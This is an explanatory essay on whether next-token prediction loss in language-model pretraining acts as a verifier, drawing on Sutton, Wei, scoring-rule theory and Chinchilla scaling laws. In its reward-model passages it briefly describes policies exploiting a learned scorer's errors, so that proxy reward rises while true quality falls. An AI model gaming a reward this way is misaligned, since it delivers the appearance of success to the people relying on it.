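# Does next-token prediction loss count as a verifier in language-model pretraining?

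## The bitter lesson and the claim that it depends on verifiers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do the first and broadest part of their training on next-token prediction. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the next-token loss measures how good the prediction was. In AI research, a verifier is an automatic procedure that determines whether, or to what degree, a candidate output succeeds at a task. A program that runs tests on code is a verifier, and so is software that implements the rules of chess. Whether the next-token loss is also a verifier matters to a wider dispute. Simple methods that use a lot of computation have often beaten methods built on human expertise, and researchers disagree about whether that can continue in fields where nobody can check success automatically.

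### How language models get their training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large corpus of existing text and compare its predicted probabilities at each position with the token that comes next. The higher the probability the model gave that token, the lower the loss. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss across the corpus. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains each next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has not been separately trained to answer questions or follow instructions.

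Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Developers usually show the base model examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. Each output the model produces receives a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions, which for a language model are its token probabilities.

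*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, explains that the reward can come from a program or from another model. Where correctness is computable, a fixed program returns the score, for example by checking whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no program can decide, as with whether a reply is helpful, developers train a second model on human preferences and use its scores. The guide recommends programs wherever the task permits them, because they need almost no compute, return the same score every time, and are hard to game as long as what they compute matches the goal. A learned scorer is an approximation, and the policy can find and exploit its errors.

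### Sutton's essay and its four cases

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay of about two pages by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, is the standard text in the dispute about computation and expertise. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat the alternatives by a wide margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat the available computation as fixed can rely on little except human knowledge of the problem. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake those that can't. The lesson is bitter because researchers find it satisfying to build in human knowledge, the approach that eventually loses. Sutton named two classes of method that seem to scale without limit: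 search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system from data or experience.

Sutton's first case is chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, where it was also important that programs learned a value function, an estimate of how good a position is, by playing against themselves. His speech recognition example is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Entrants who used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical systems built on hidden Markov models, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, researchers once designed systems to look for edges or generalized cylinders.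 Modern neural networks keep only convolution (applying the same small filter across an image) and a few kinds of invariance, and they perform much better.

Deep Blue, the oldest case in Sutton's essay, owed something to the human expertise it supposedly defeated. Nielsen, a physicist and writer who published rough notes on the essay, pointed out that Deep Blue evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second but also used about 8,000 features to judge them, many drawn from expert knowledge. One of those features, on the value of a rook behind a pawn that threatens a capture, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid. AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, fits Sutton's account far better, though Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. None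 of this refutes Sutton's claim about what wins "ultimately".

Sutton's essay does not discuss how a system or its designers could tell that it was succeeding, and it mentions neither verification nor reward. Drew Breunig addressed this gap in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025). He observed that Sutton chose fields in which the objective is easy to quantify: chess and Go have clear winners, speech can be matched directly to written text, and people can easily label most subjects in images. All four fields therefore had some check, but the checks came from different sources.

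| Field | What scaled | The check of success | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep search | Win, draw or loss; during search, a score for each position | The rules; experts who tuned the scoring |
| Go | Search, with learning by self-play | Win or loss; during search, a learned value function | The rules; the program's own games |
| Speech | Statistical models, then deep learning | Match with a written transcript | People who transcribed recordings |
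| Vision | Deep neural networks | Match with a label | People who annotated images |

A program can use the rules of Go to score any finished game, even one unlike anything a human has played, so it can generate as much scored experience as its owners can pay for. In speech recognition, a transcript serves as a reference answer, meaning a stored answer that software compares with an output. Each transcript can score attempts at only one recording, so a thousand more reference answers require someone to transcribe a thousand more recordings. The comparison is automatic in both settings, but in speech and vision people have to supply the reference answers. All of Sutton's cases therefore had an automatic check only if comparison with answers that people wrote down counts as one. That is a fairly generous reading of "automatic", and whether pretraining has a verifier will depend heavily on whether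 we accept it.

### The Verification Principle

In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), written more than seventeen years before *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton proposed the Verification Principle, that an AI system can gain and keep knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He argued on practical grounds that if a system cannot tell whether it is working, a person has to find and fix its errors, and the system can then never grow beyond what people can monitor and understand.

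Sutton discusses Deep Blue here as well, as a partial success. Early chess programs contained advice about which moves to make in which kinds of position. As programmers added rules, the rules interacted unexpectedly and the programs became brittle. Deep Blue needed no such advice, because its search tree showed whether a move led to a good position. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it relied on a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed for itself. TD-Gammon, a championship-strength backgammon program, did assess and improve its own scoring function, which Sutton counted as a major strength. Almost no search-based system, however, checked its assumptions about what each action would lead to. A programmer can write these down exactly for chess, but not for a question such as how long it will take to drive to work.

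CYC, Doug Lenat's long-running project to enter large amounts of general knowledge into a database by hand, is at the other extreme. CYC may contain the statement that birds have wings, but it has no way to check whether they do. In a companion note dated 14 November 2001, Sutton calls this approach "database AI" and describes it as the opposite of what he wanted, because it accepts that people will maintain the knowledge indefinitely.

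The note also explains more exactly what a verifier is. Knowing how to do something is separate from being able to check that it has worked. A robot may have a complete procedure for getting to the lunchroom but no way to test whether it has arrived. In Sutton's best example, a robot with a visual chair detector has knowledge connected to its sensors, but it still depends on people to say which things are chairs. If it also has routines for trying to sit and a way to measure whether it is sitting, it can correct its own idea of what one can sit on.

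The four cases in *The Bitter Lesson* do not all meet this stricter standard. An image classifier trained on annotated photographs is like the first robot, because people told it which things were chairs. Under the 2001 principle it cannot verify what it knows, yet *The Bitter Lesson* includes computer vision among its successes. Both essays criticize knowledge that researchers build in by hand, but the 2001 essay says it fails because the system cannot check it, while the 2019 essay says it fails because it makes poor use of growing computation. Sutton did not connect the two explanations in the later essay, and a reader who wants to connect them has to decide whether checking by people counts or only checking by the system itself.

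### Verifier's law

The idea came back with the success of reinforcement learning on language models. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei began by observing that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about the same effort either way. Some are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

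Verifier's law, in Wei's formulation, holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds a prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that the task has five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Fast to verify: checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
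3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei's explanation is that a neural network can learn quickly when the five conditions hold, because it can go through many updates that each carry a lot of signal. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests candidate solutions to problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 unit hexagons. Wei also stresses that people can make a task more verifiable by doing work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a competition maths problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for code.

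Wei's main evidence is benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks proposed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a benchmark without those properties is unlikely to become popular, as Wei notes. The popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks that could show whether AI succeeds or fails at them.

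Wei's law is about how easy it is to train AI on a given task. His essay mentions neither the bitter lesson nor pretraining, and it makes no claim about why general methods beat specialised ones. The law predicts that AI will solve all verifiable tasks but leaves open what happens to the rest. Only the word "proportional" implies that those tasks are harder to train on, and nobody has defined a scale for that difficulty.

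### Assembling the precondition

Together, these texts give a stronger claim, which can be called the verifier precondition. The claim is that general methods that use a lot of computation won where success could be checked easily and automatically, and that they need such a check to win. The first part is a historical observation, and the second means that without a verifier, more computation will not bring the same kind of success.

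Several recent authors come close to making this claim. Breunig endorses something like the first half and uses it to warn businesses, most of which, in his experience, cannot define their objectives clearly. He adds a separate condition, that the field has to be representable as data. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) identifies the cost, automation and availability of verification as the true constraint on scaling, but it is about using extra computation when a model answers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was discussing which jobs AI will automate when he wrote in a November 2025 post, reposted by MarketNews, that verifiable tasks progress rapidly, while others have to rely on generalization or on "weaker means like imitation".

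*Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating outright that the bitter lesson depends on verifiers. It argues that the usual summary of the lesson is incomplete. In games, code and mathematical reasoning, scalable learning came paired with evaluators that define success, and the paper holds that a field's progress depends less on data or computation than on whether it has a feedback channel that scales. But it stops short of making verifiers a full precondition. It argues that without reliable feedback, scaling still improves imitation and makes outputs more plausible, but there is no robust way to make them correct. Its examples are video and 3D generation, and it describes the results in video as impressive. The full precondition is thus a reading assembled from several sources, none of which states it. Sutton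 came closest to a strict claim of necessity in 2001, but he was writing about how a system maintains knowledge.

There is still a decent argument for the second half. Zhou and colleagues split the error of an imperfect check into random noise and systematic bias. Noise mostly wastes effort. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), picking the best of 4,096 candidates using a check whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality still gave about half the gain of a perfect check. Bias is worse, because strong optimization finds the outputs that the check overrates. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which training against a fixed learned reward model kept raising the reward model's score while actual quality peaked and then fell. If that is typical, more computation can do harm without a sound check, which is roughly what has to be true for the precondition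 to hold.

The historical half is weaker, for the same reason as Wei's benchmarks. People could hardly recognise a victory for any method, general or specialised, in a field with no agreed measure of success. A list of famous victories will therefore contain only fields with a measure, whether or not the measure helped computation win. Because all four cases had checks, they cannot show that checks were necessary. Testing that would require a case in which a general method had no verifier and either scaled a long way or clearly failed to.

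### Where pretraining fits

Pretraining may be such a case. It is a general method, requires almost no linguistic theory from its designers, and has used far more computation than any example in Sutton's essay. But whether it is an example of the bitter lesson is disputed. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay by Anna Rogers for the 2026 blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that language models depend on human knowledge as heavily as ever, but that the knowledge now comes from the people who wrote the training text. A chess program can generate new games itself, whereas people have to write the documents used in pretraining. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, Sutton left the question open.

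If pretraining does count as a general method that won, one simple view is that its loss was a verifier all along. Software computes the loss exactly at every token, with no human in the loop, by comparing the model's prediction with the text, much as it compares a speech recogniser's output with a transcript. Pretraining then joins the four older cases, and the precondition holds. The other simple view is that pretraining had no verifier, because the loss scores predictions of text that other people wrote, whether true or false, and never scores the model's own answers. In that case, the most heavily scaled method in the field succeeded without a verifier, and the precondition fails.

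## What the next-token loss measures

Choosing between these two views requires a closer look at how training computes the loss and at what a low loss means.

### One training step

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and that each city name is one token. The training program gives the model the first five words, and the model turns them into a list of a few thousand numbers. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes this list as a summary of the context. Each token in the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of tokens, has its own list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result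 by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

The program then looks up the token that comes next in the recorded sentence. The loss at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(recorded token, given the context)

If the recorded token is "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.357 nats. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is 0.010 nats, and at 0.01 it is 4.605 nats. The loss is zero only if the model gave the recorded token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the other tokens.

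Finally, the program changes the model's parameters. It computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes the recorded token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. If the model gave Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, a sentence that ends in Canberra pushes Canberra's score up and Sydney's down, both in proportion to 0.3. Computing the gradient over the whole corpus before each update would take far too much computation, so developers average it over a small random batch of text. As Aboulalaâ notes, the batch gradient fluctuates around the full one but equals it on average.

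The model's own predictions don't change the context it is given during training. Even if it gave Sydney a probability of 0.9, the context for the next prediction would still read "The capital of Australia is Canberra", because the document says so. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It takes very little code, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows with nanoGPT, a compact public implementation of a language model. The targets are the input tokens shifted by one place, and a single call computes the loss at all positions in parallel. This parallel computation is possible only because the whole text already exists. When a model generates text, it has to produce one token before it can predict the next.

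*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that discussions of language models too often conflate predicting the next token of a recorded text with generating text. The pretraining loss measures the first. If a model writes "Sydney" while generating, every later token follows from a context that the model itself produced, and the loss does not measure how well it continues from there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, make the same point in reinforcement-learning terms, saying that teacher forcing uses samples from the corpus, not from the model.

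### Why the best score goes to the model that matches the text

If the corpus contained only one sentence about Australia's capital, repeated updates would push Canberra's probability towards one. But in real corpora, different tokens follow the same words. In an invented example, suppose Canberra follows "The capital of Australia is" 70% of the time and Sydney, a common mistake, follows it 30% of the time. A model's expected loss is then 0.7 times its loss on Canberra plus 0.3 times its loss on Sydney.

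| Probability given to Canberra | Probability given to Sydney | Expected loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |

The model whose probabilities match the shares in the text has the lowest loss. The model that is nearly certain of the right answer has more than twice that loss, which is also higher than the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. Almost all of the nearly certain model's loss comes from the sentences that end in Sydney, on each of which its loss is 4.605 nats.

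The gradient also moves the probability of Canberra toward 0.7. At 0.7, the upward pushes from 70% of the sentences cancel the downward pushes from the other 30%. At 0.99, the downward pushes are about forty times as strong on average, so further training on this text would make the truthful model less truthful.

This is a general property of the loss. A scoring rule is a way of scoring a forecast once the outcome is known. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give the standard definition: a rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. To see that log loss is strictly proper, write q for the actual distribution of the next token in the text and p for the model's distribution. The expected loss splits into two parts:

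expected loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) = −Σ q ln q

D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

The sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. H(q) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that would remain even for a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the text's distribution to the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are identical. In the example, the entropy is 0.611 nats. The copying model has a divergence of zero, and the truthful model has a divergence of 0.778, so its total loss is 1.389.

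Training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy of the text is fixed. Apart from that constant, the loss measures fidelity, which is how closely the model's probabilities match the distribution of the text. Neither term measures whether a sentence is true; as Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means "typical, not correct".

The example is simplified, because a real model usually sees much more than five words. The share of sentences that end in Sydney is presumably smaller in an atlas than in a forum thread of bad quiz answers, and the loss is lowest for a model that tells these settings apart and gives the right shares in each. A model can therefore achieve very high fidelity and still put nearly all its probability on Canberra when the preceding text looks like an atlas. But in a setting where people usually write Sydney, Sydney is the better prediction.

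A different proper scoring rule would not change the ranking either. The Brier score uses squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, and in the form Shao and colleagues use, higher is better. It gives the three models in the table 0.58, 0.50 and 0.41, the same order as log loss. Shao and colleagues replaced log loss with token-level versions of the Brier score and another strictly proper rule, and reported better translation and summarisation, including when they fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. So log loss may not be the best rule to train with, but under any strictly proper rule, a model gets the best expected score by matching the distribution of the text, whatever the text contains.

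Log loss differs from other strictly proper scoring rules in two ways. First, it is the only one that depends solely on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. Second, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, adding the losses at every position gives minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole document. Matching every next-token distribution is therefore the same as matching the distribution of entire texts. The Brier rule could not score that distribution directly, because it would have to sum over far too many possible texts.

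The divergence is also asymmetric. A model that puts 5% of its probability on continuations nobody writes, and divides the rest correctly, loses only 0.051 nats. The truthful model lost 0.778 nats by giving too little probability to something people do write. Log loss thus penalizes omissions much more heavily than it penalizes a little probability spread over continuations nobody writes. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with language models' tendency to hallucinate, or produce fluent falsehoods.

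### Free and exact, but relative to a sample

Next-token loss needs no annotators because the corpus already contains the answers. A trillion-token corpus yields about a trillion scored predictions, and getting another trillion requires more text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that RLVR, by contrast, needs questions paired with checkable answers, which are scarce.

The next-token loss can be computed exactly, without a judge. The model's probabilities and the recorded token determine its value, so any two correct programs will agree up to rounding. But only the comparison with the recorded token is exact in this way. When developers use an average loss to describe how well a model predicts text in general, the number depends on three choices they have made.

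The loss depends most on the corpus. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran the same small model, OLMo 2 1B, on different kinds of text and found clearly higher losses on poetry than on web pages or Wikipedia. Changing the corpus can even reverse the ranking of two unchanged models. If someone removed most of the mistaken sentences from the invented corpus, so that 99% of the remaining sentences named Canberra, the truthful model's expected loss would fall from 1.389 to 0.056, and the 70/30 model would now do worse, at 0.365.

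Developers usually report the loss per token, so the figure depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra" instead of keeping it as one token. The second piece is nearly certain after the first, so the total loss on the name hardly changes, but the average per token is about half as large. Losses from models with different tokenizers must therefore be converted to a common unit before they can be compared. Scheibner and colleagues converted theirs to losses per character, using each model's average of roughly four to five characters per token.

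The third choice is the sample on which developers measure the loss. A model could in principle do perfectly on its training text by memorising it, but, as Aboulalaâ points out, a pure record of the corpus would give zero probability to every new text. Developers therefore keep some text out of training and measure the loss there. With corpora this large, it is hard to be sure that the training data contains none of the test text. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had lower losses than its predecessor Gopher, but Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that such leakage might explain part of the difference, because Chinchilla had trained on four times as much data. One remedy is to use text that appeared after training. Scheibner and colleagues could test models this way because their sources included dated BBC news articles.

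### How the loss falls with scale

What made this loss so useful to developers is that it falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. The best-known description of the pattern comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. The three terms correspond to three sources of loss:

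- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which according to Hoffmann and colleagues should equal the entropy of natural text.
- A/N^α is the shortfall of a model that has only N parameters, even if its training were perfect.
- B/D^β is the additional shortfall from training on a finite sample with a finite number of updates.

In terms of the earlier split, E stands for the entropy and the other two terms together stand for the divergence.

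The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. Their estimates of the constants differed noticeably from the published values.

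| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best number of training tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The 2022 paper had rounded β to 0.28, which distorted the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. More importantly, the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors where it should have summed them. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The new constants also bring the paper's three methods of analysis into agreement. The old constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods supported the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

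The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. With the re-estimated constants, halving the second term takes about 7 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes nearly 7 times as much text. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.974 nats, only 0.157 above E. A model with four times the parameters and a quarter of the text would take about the same compute to train and would have a loss of 1.992. Developers can therefore end up deciding how to spend very large budgets based on differences in loss that look tiny.

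The fit cannot establish that Chinchilla was within 0.157 nats of perfect fidelity, because the two estimates of E differ by 0.124 nats, which is most of that gap. Nobody can observe E, since that would take an infinitely large model and infinite data. The fitted constants are also imprecise. In the re-estimate, the standard error of B is more than half of B. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They found alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's result, but the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better fitting software would help only partly. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

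Chinchilla's advice on how to divide computation between model size and data has held up better than its constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and confirmed that advice.

A fitted E describes a particular corpus, tokenizer and context length. Calling it "the entropy of natural text", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and many other accounts still do, also wrongly suggests that it is a fixed property of language. A measured loss can only put an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found that on web text the loss kept falling as they gave models more preceding context, with no sign of levelling off at about 10,000 characters, so the uncertainty in the next token depends on how much of the document the predictor has read. E is still useful, but it is not the point at which a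 model would have learned everything there is to learn from text.

The scaling law also describes only the loss. We need separate evidence to know how well a lower loss predicts better performance on the tasks people care about.

### People are worse at this than small models

Comparing a model's next-token loss with human performance can help make sense of it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a text to estimate the entropy of English. Scheibner and colleagues remark that language models now train to do well at essentially the same task. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares people and models on a modern version that uses web text.

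In the first experiment, 60 participants worked through random passages, guessing the most likely next token at each position and then seeing the right one. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, was more accurate than every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%.

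The loss depends on the probability given to the real next token, so the second experiment tried to estimate people's probabilities rather than their single best guesses. Because people cannot state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, the researchers showed 54 participants a passage with two candidate tokens, one real and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They asked how likely each token was to be the real one. From the answers they estimated human perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave someone equally unsure. People again did worse than GPT-2 small.

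The first result is fairly solid. The second is less reliable because its method assumes that all participants share the same probabilities, restricts answers to eleven fixed percentages, and penalises people for stating probabilities badly as well as for predicting text badly. Shlegeris and colleagues acknowledge most of this. In both experiments, people may also have struggled with the odd ways tokenizers split words. When the researchers looked only at whole-word tokens, the gap in the first experiment shrank considerably, but the models they compared still outperformed people.

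GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, even though it wrote much worse than they did, with sentences that wandered and contradicted each other. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by the difference between the two tasks. Writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires weighing every plausible continuation and using any clue that shifts the odds, including clues unrelated to quality. Prediction also draws on a huge store of facts and names. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* warns that the models' wider knowledge may account for part of their lead, which would leave open whether they can plan.

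A competent predictor can also guess wrong. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B, a far more capable model than GPT-2, on solutions to competition maths problems. At the hardest positions, where another model's probabilities were spread most widely, Qwen's top guess was right only 21% of the time. A solution can often continue in several equally good ways, but only the one its author chose counts as right.

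The loss can therefore rank models on the same text, but no loss value marks human-level ability at anything except predicting text. It also weights every token equally. In a 1,000-token article, the truthful model's penalty of 0.778 nats for strongly favoring Canberra adds less than 0.001 to the average loss, although the name of the capital may be the one thing the reader wanted to know.

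## What a verifier does, and which parts of the job the loss does

In mathematical terms, a verifier is a function v(x, y) of a task x and a candidate output y, and its value is the verdict. For maths problems with known answers, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, use this version:

v(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y is equivalent to the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

A verifier applies the same check to a candidate solution whether it came from a student, a language model or a random-number generator. The next-token loss takes the model's predicted probabilities for the next token and the token that actually follows in the training text, so it has no input for something the model has written.

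### Four verifiers at work

Suppose the task is to find the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the answer key, which is 8. It ignores the working, so a solution with bad reasoning that happens to end in 8 passes. It can also fail good solutions. Yang and colleagues note that rule-based checks often misjudge answers when the reference answer has a complicated format.

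Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the task is to sort a list, a test might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Any program that returns the right lists passes, however it is written. A wrong program also passes if the tests miss its errors. The 6,753 programming problems used for training in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came with extensive additional tests to catch more of these errors.

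A proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) points out that a mathematician can take years to find a proof that Lean can check in seconds. Lean doesn't need a correct proof for comparison, but someone has to translate the problem into the formal language. If the translation is wrong, Lean will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated theorem.

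A learned reward model, by contrast, only estimates how good an output is. Yang and colleagues distinguish models that score only the final result from models that score each step of the reasoning. Some newer verifiers are language models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and have done better than networks that return only a number.

### How the loss compares

| | Answer key | Unit tests | Proof checker | Reward model | Next-token loss |
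|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it judge an output or a forecast? | Output | Output | Output | Output | Forecast |
| Does it judge the model's own samples or recorded text? | Own samples | Own samples | Own samples | Own samples | Recorded text |
| Can it accept several right answers? | Any route to the one final answer | Any program that passes | Any valid proof | Yes, with errors | Only by rewarding divided forecasts |
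| Can it judge an output with no reference? | No | Yes, but someone must supply expected results | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it recognise an answer better than any it has seen? | No | Yes, if the tests measure the improvement | Yes, such as the first proof of a theorem | Sometimes, unreliably | No |

In the Canberra example, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3. If the document continues with Canberra, the loss is 0.357 nats. An answer key would grade an answer sampled from those probabilities, returning 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. The loss is the same whichever answer is sampled, because it depends on the probability the model gave Canberra, not on the sampled answer. Developers can use the same text to build a separate signal that does check outputs, by testing whether the model's chosen token matches the recorded one, and some reinforcement-learning methods do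 this.

A low loss also guarantees little about what a model will write. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) presents an argument about image models that carries over to text. Suppose a mixture generates each whole document from an excellent model with probability 1% and from random noise otherwise. Its samples are garbage 99% of the time. Yet it gives every real document at least one hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its total loss on a document is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher, however long the document is. Over 1,000 tokens, that comes to less than 0.005 nats per token, which is smaller than the 0.018 difference in the earlier comparison between two ways of allocating Chinchilla's training compute.

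Teacher forcing makes this possible. When the mixture predicts a real document, the first few recorded tokens make it clear that the text is not noise, and from then on its predictions are nearly those of the excellent model. It never has to start a document itself. Nobody trains a model like this on purpose, and real models with low losses generally do write better than those with high losses, but researchers learned that by looking at samples and could not have learned it from the loss alone.

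The loss also differs from a verifier when there are several right answers. Suppose half of all authors begin a certain kind of solution with "Let" and half with "Suppose", and the choice doesn't affect the mathematics. A model that nearly always begins with "Let" can write perfect solutions, and no answer key or proof checker would penalise it. But if it gives "Let" a probability of 0.99 and "Suppose" 0.01, its expected loss on that word is 2.31 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, the lowest possible. So the loss allows for several right answers only when the model divides its probability among them in proportion to how often people write them.

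Next-token loss cannot be computed for a new question that has no recorded continuation. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives an example of a check that needs no reference, AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem. Software can confirm that 11 unit hexagons fit inside a larger one without overlapping, and can measure the larger one, so a packing tighter than any published one gets a record score. But if a corpus contains only the published packings, a model that puts most of its probability on the better one will have a higher loss than a model that reproduces the published ones. He et al. stress that compilers and proof checkers work just as reliably as a model improves and its outputs become harder and more sophisticated.

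An answer key has the same two limits as the loss. It is useless without a reference answer, and if the key is wrong, a right answer fails. Anyone who accepts answer keys as verifiers therefore cannot reject the loss merely because it needs text that people wrote. He and colleagues list unlabelled text alongside compilers and proof checkers as an external source of reward, because a model can be compared with text it did not produce. The better reasons to deny that the loss is a verifier are that it scores forecasts instead of outputs, and does so only in contexts that people wrote.

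### One loss, two tasks

Wei's five properties describe a task together with its check, so how they apply to the next-token loss depends on what we take the task to be. The table applies them twice.

| Property | Task: predict this corpus | Task: write a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes. The document settles which token came next. | Often no. People disagree about what is good, and the document contains one author's choice. |
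| Fast to verify | Yes. Once the model has produced its probabilities, each token needs one logarithm. | No. The computation is fast, but it returns no verdict on the answer. |
| Scalable to verify | Yes. A program scores all positions in a document in parallel. | No. Sampling a thousand answers adds nothing to score. |
| Low noise | Yes. The loss on this corpus is what success means here. | No. In the Canberra example, the model that is nearly always right has more than twice the loss of the one that copies people's mistakes. |
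| Continuous reward | Yes. Any two forecasts receive numbers that a program can rank. | No. The numbers rank forecasts, not several answers to one question. |

As a check on prediction, the loss has all five properties. Wei notes that benchmarks usually lack the fifth, a continuous score, because they mark each solution right or wrong, and that researchers have to average over many examples to get one. The loss gives a continuous score on a single token.

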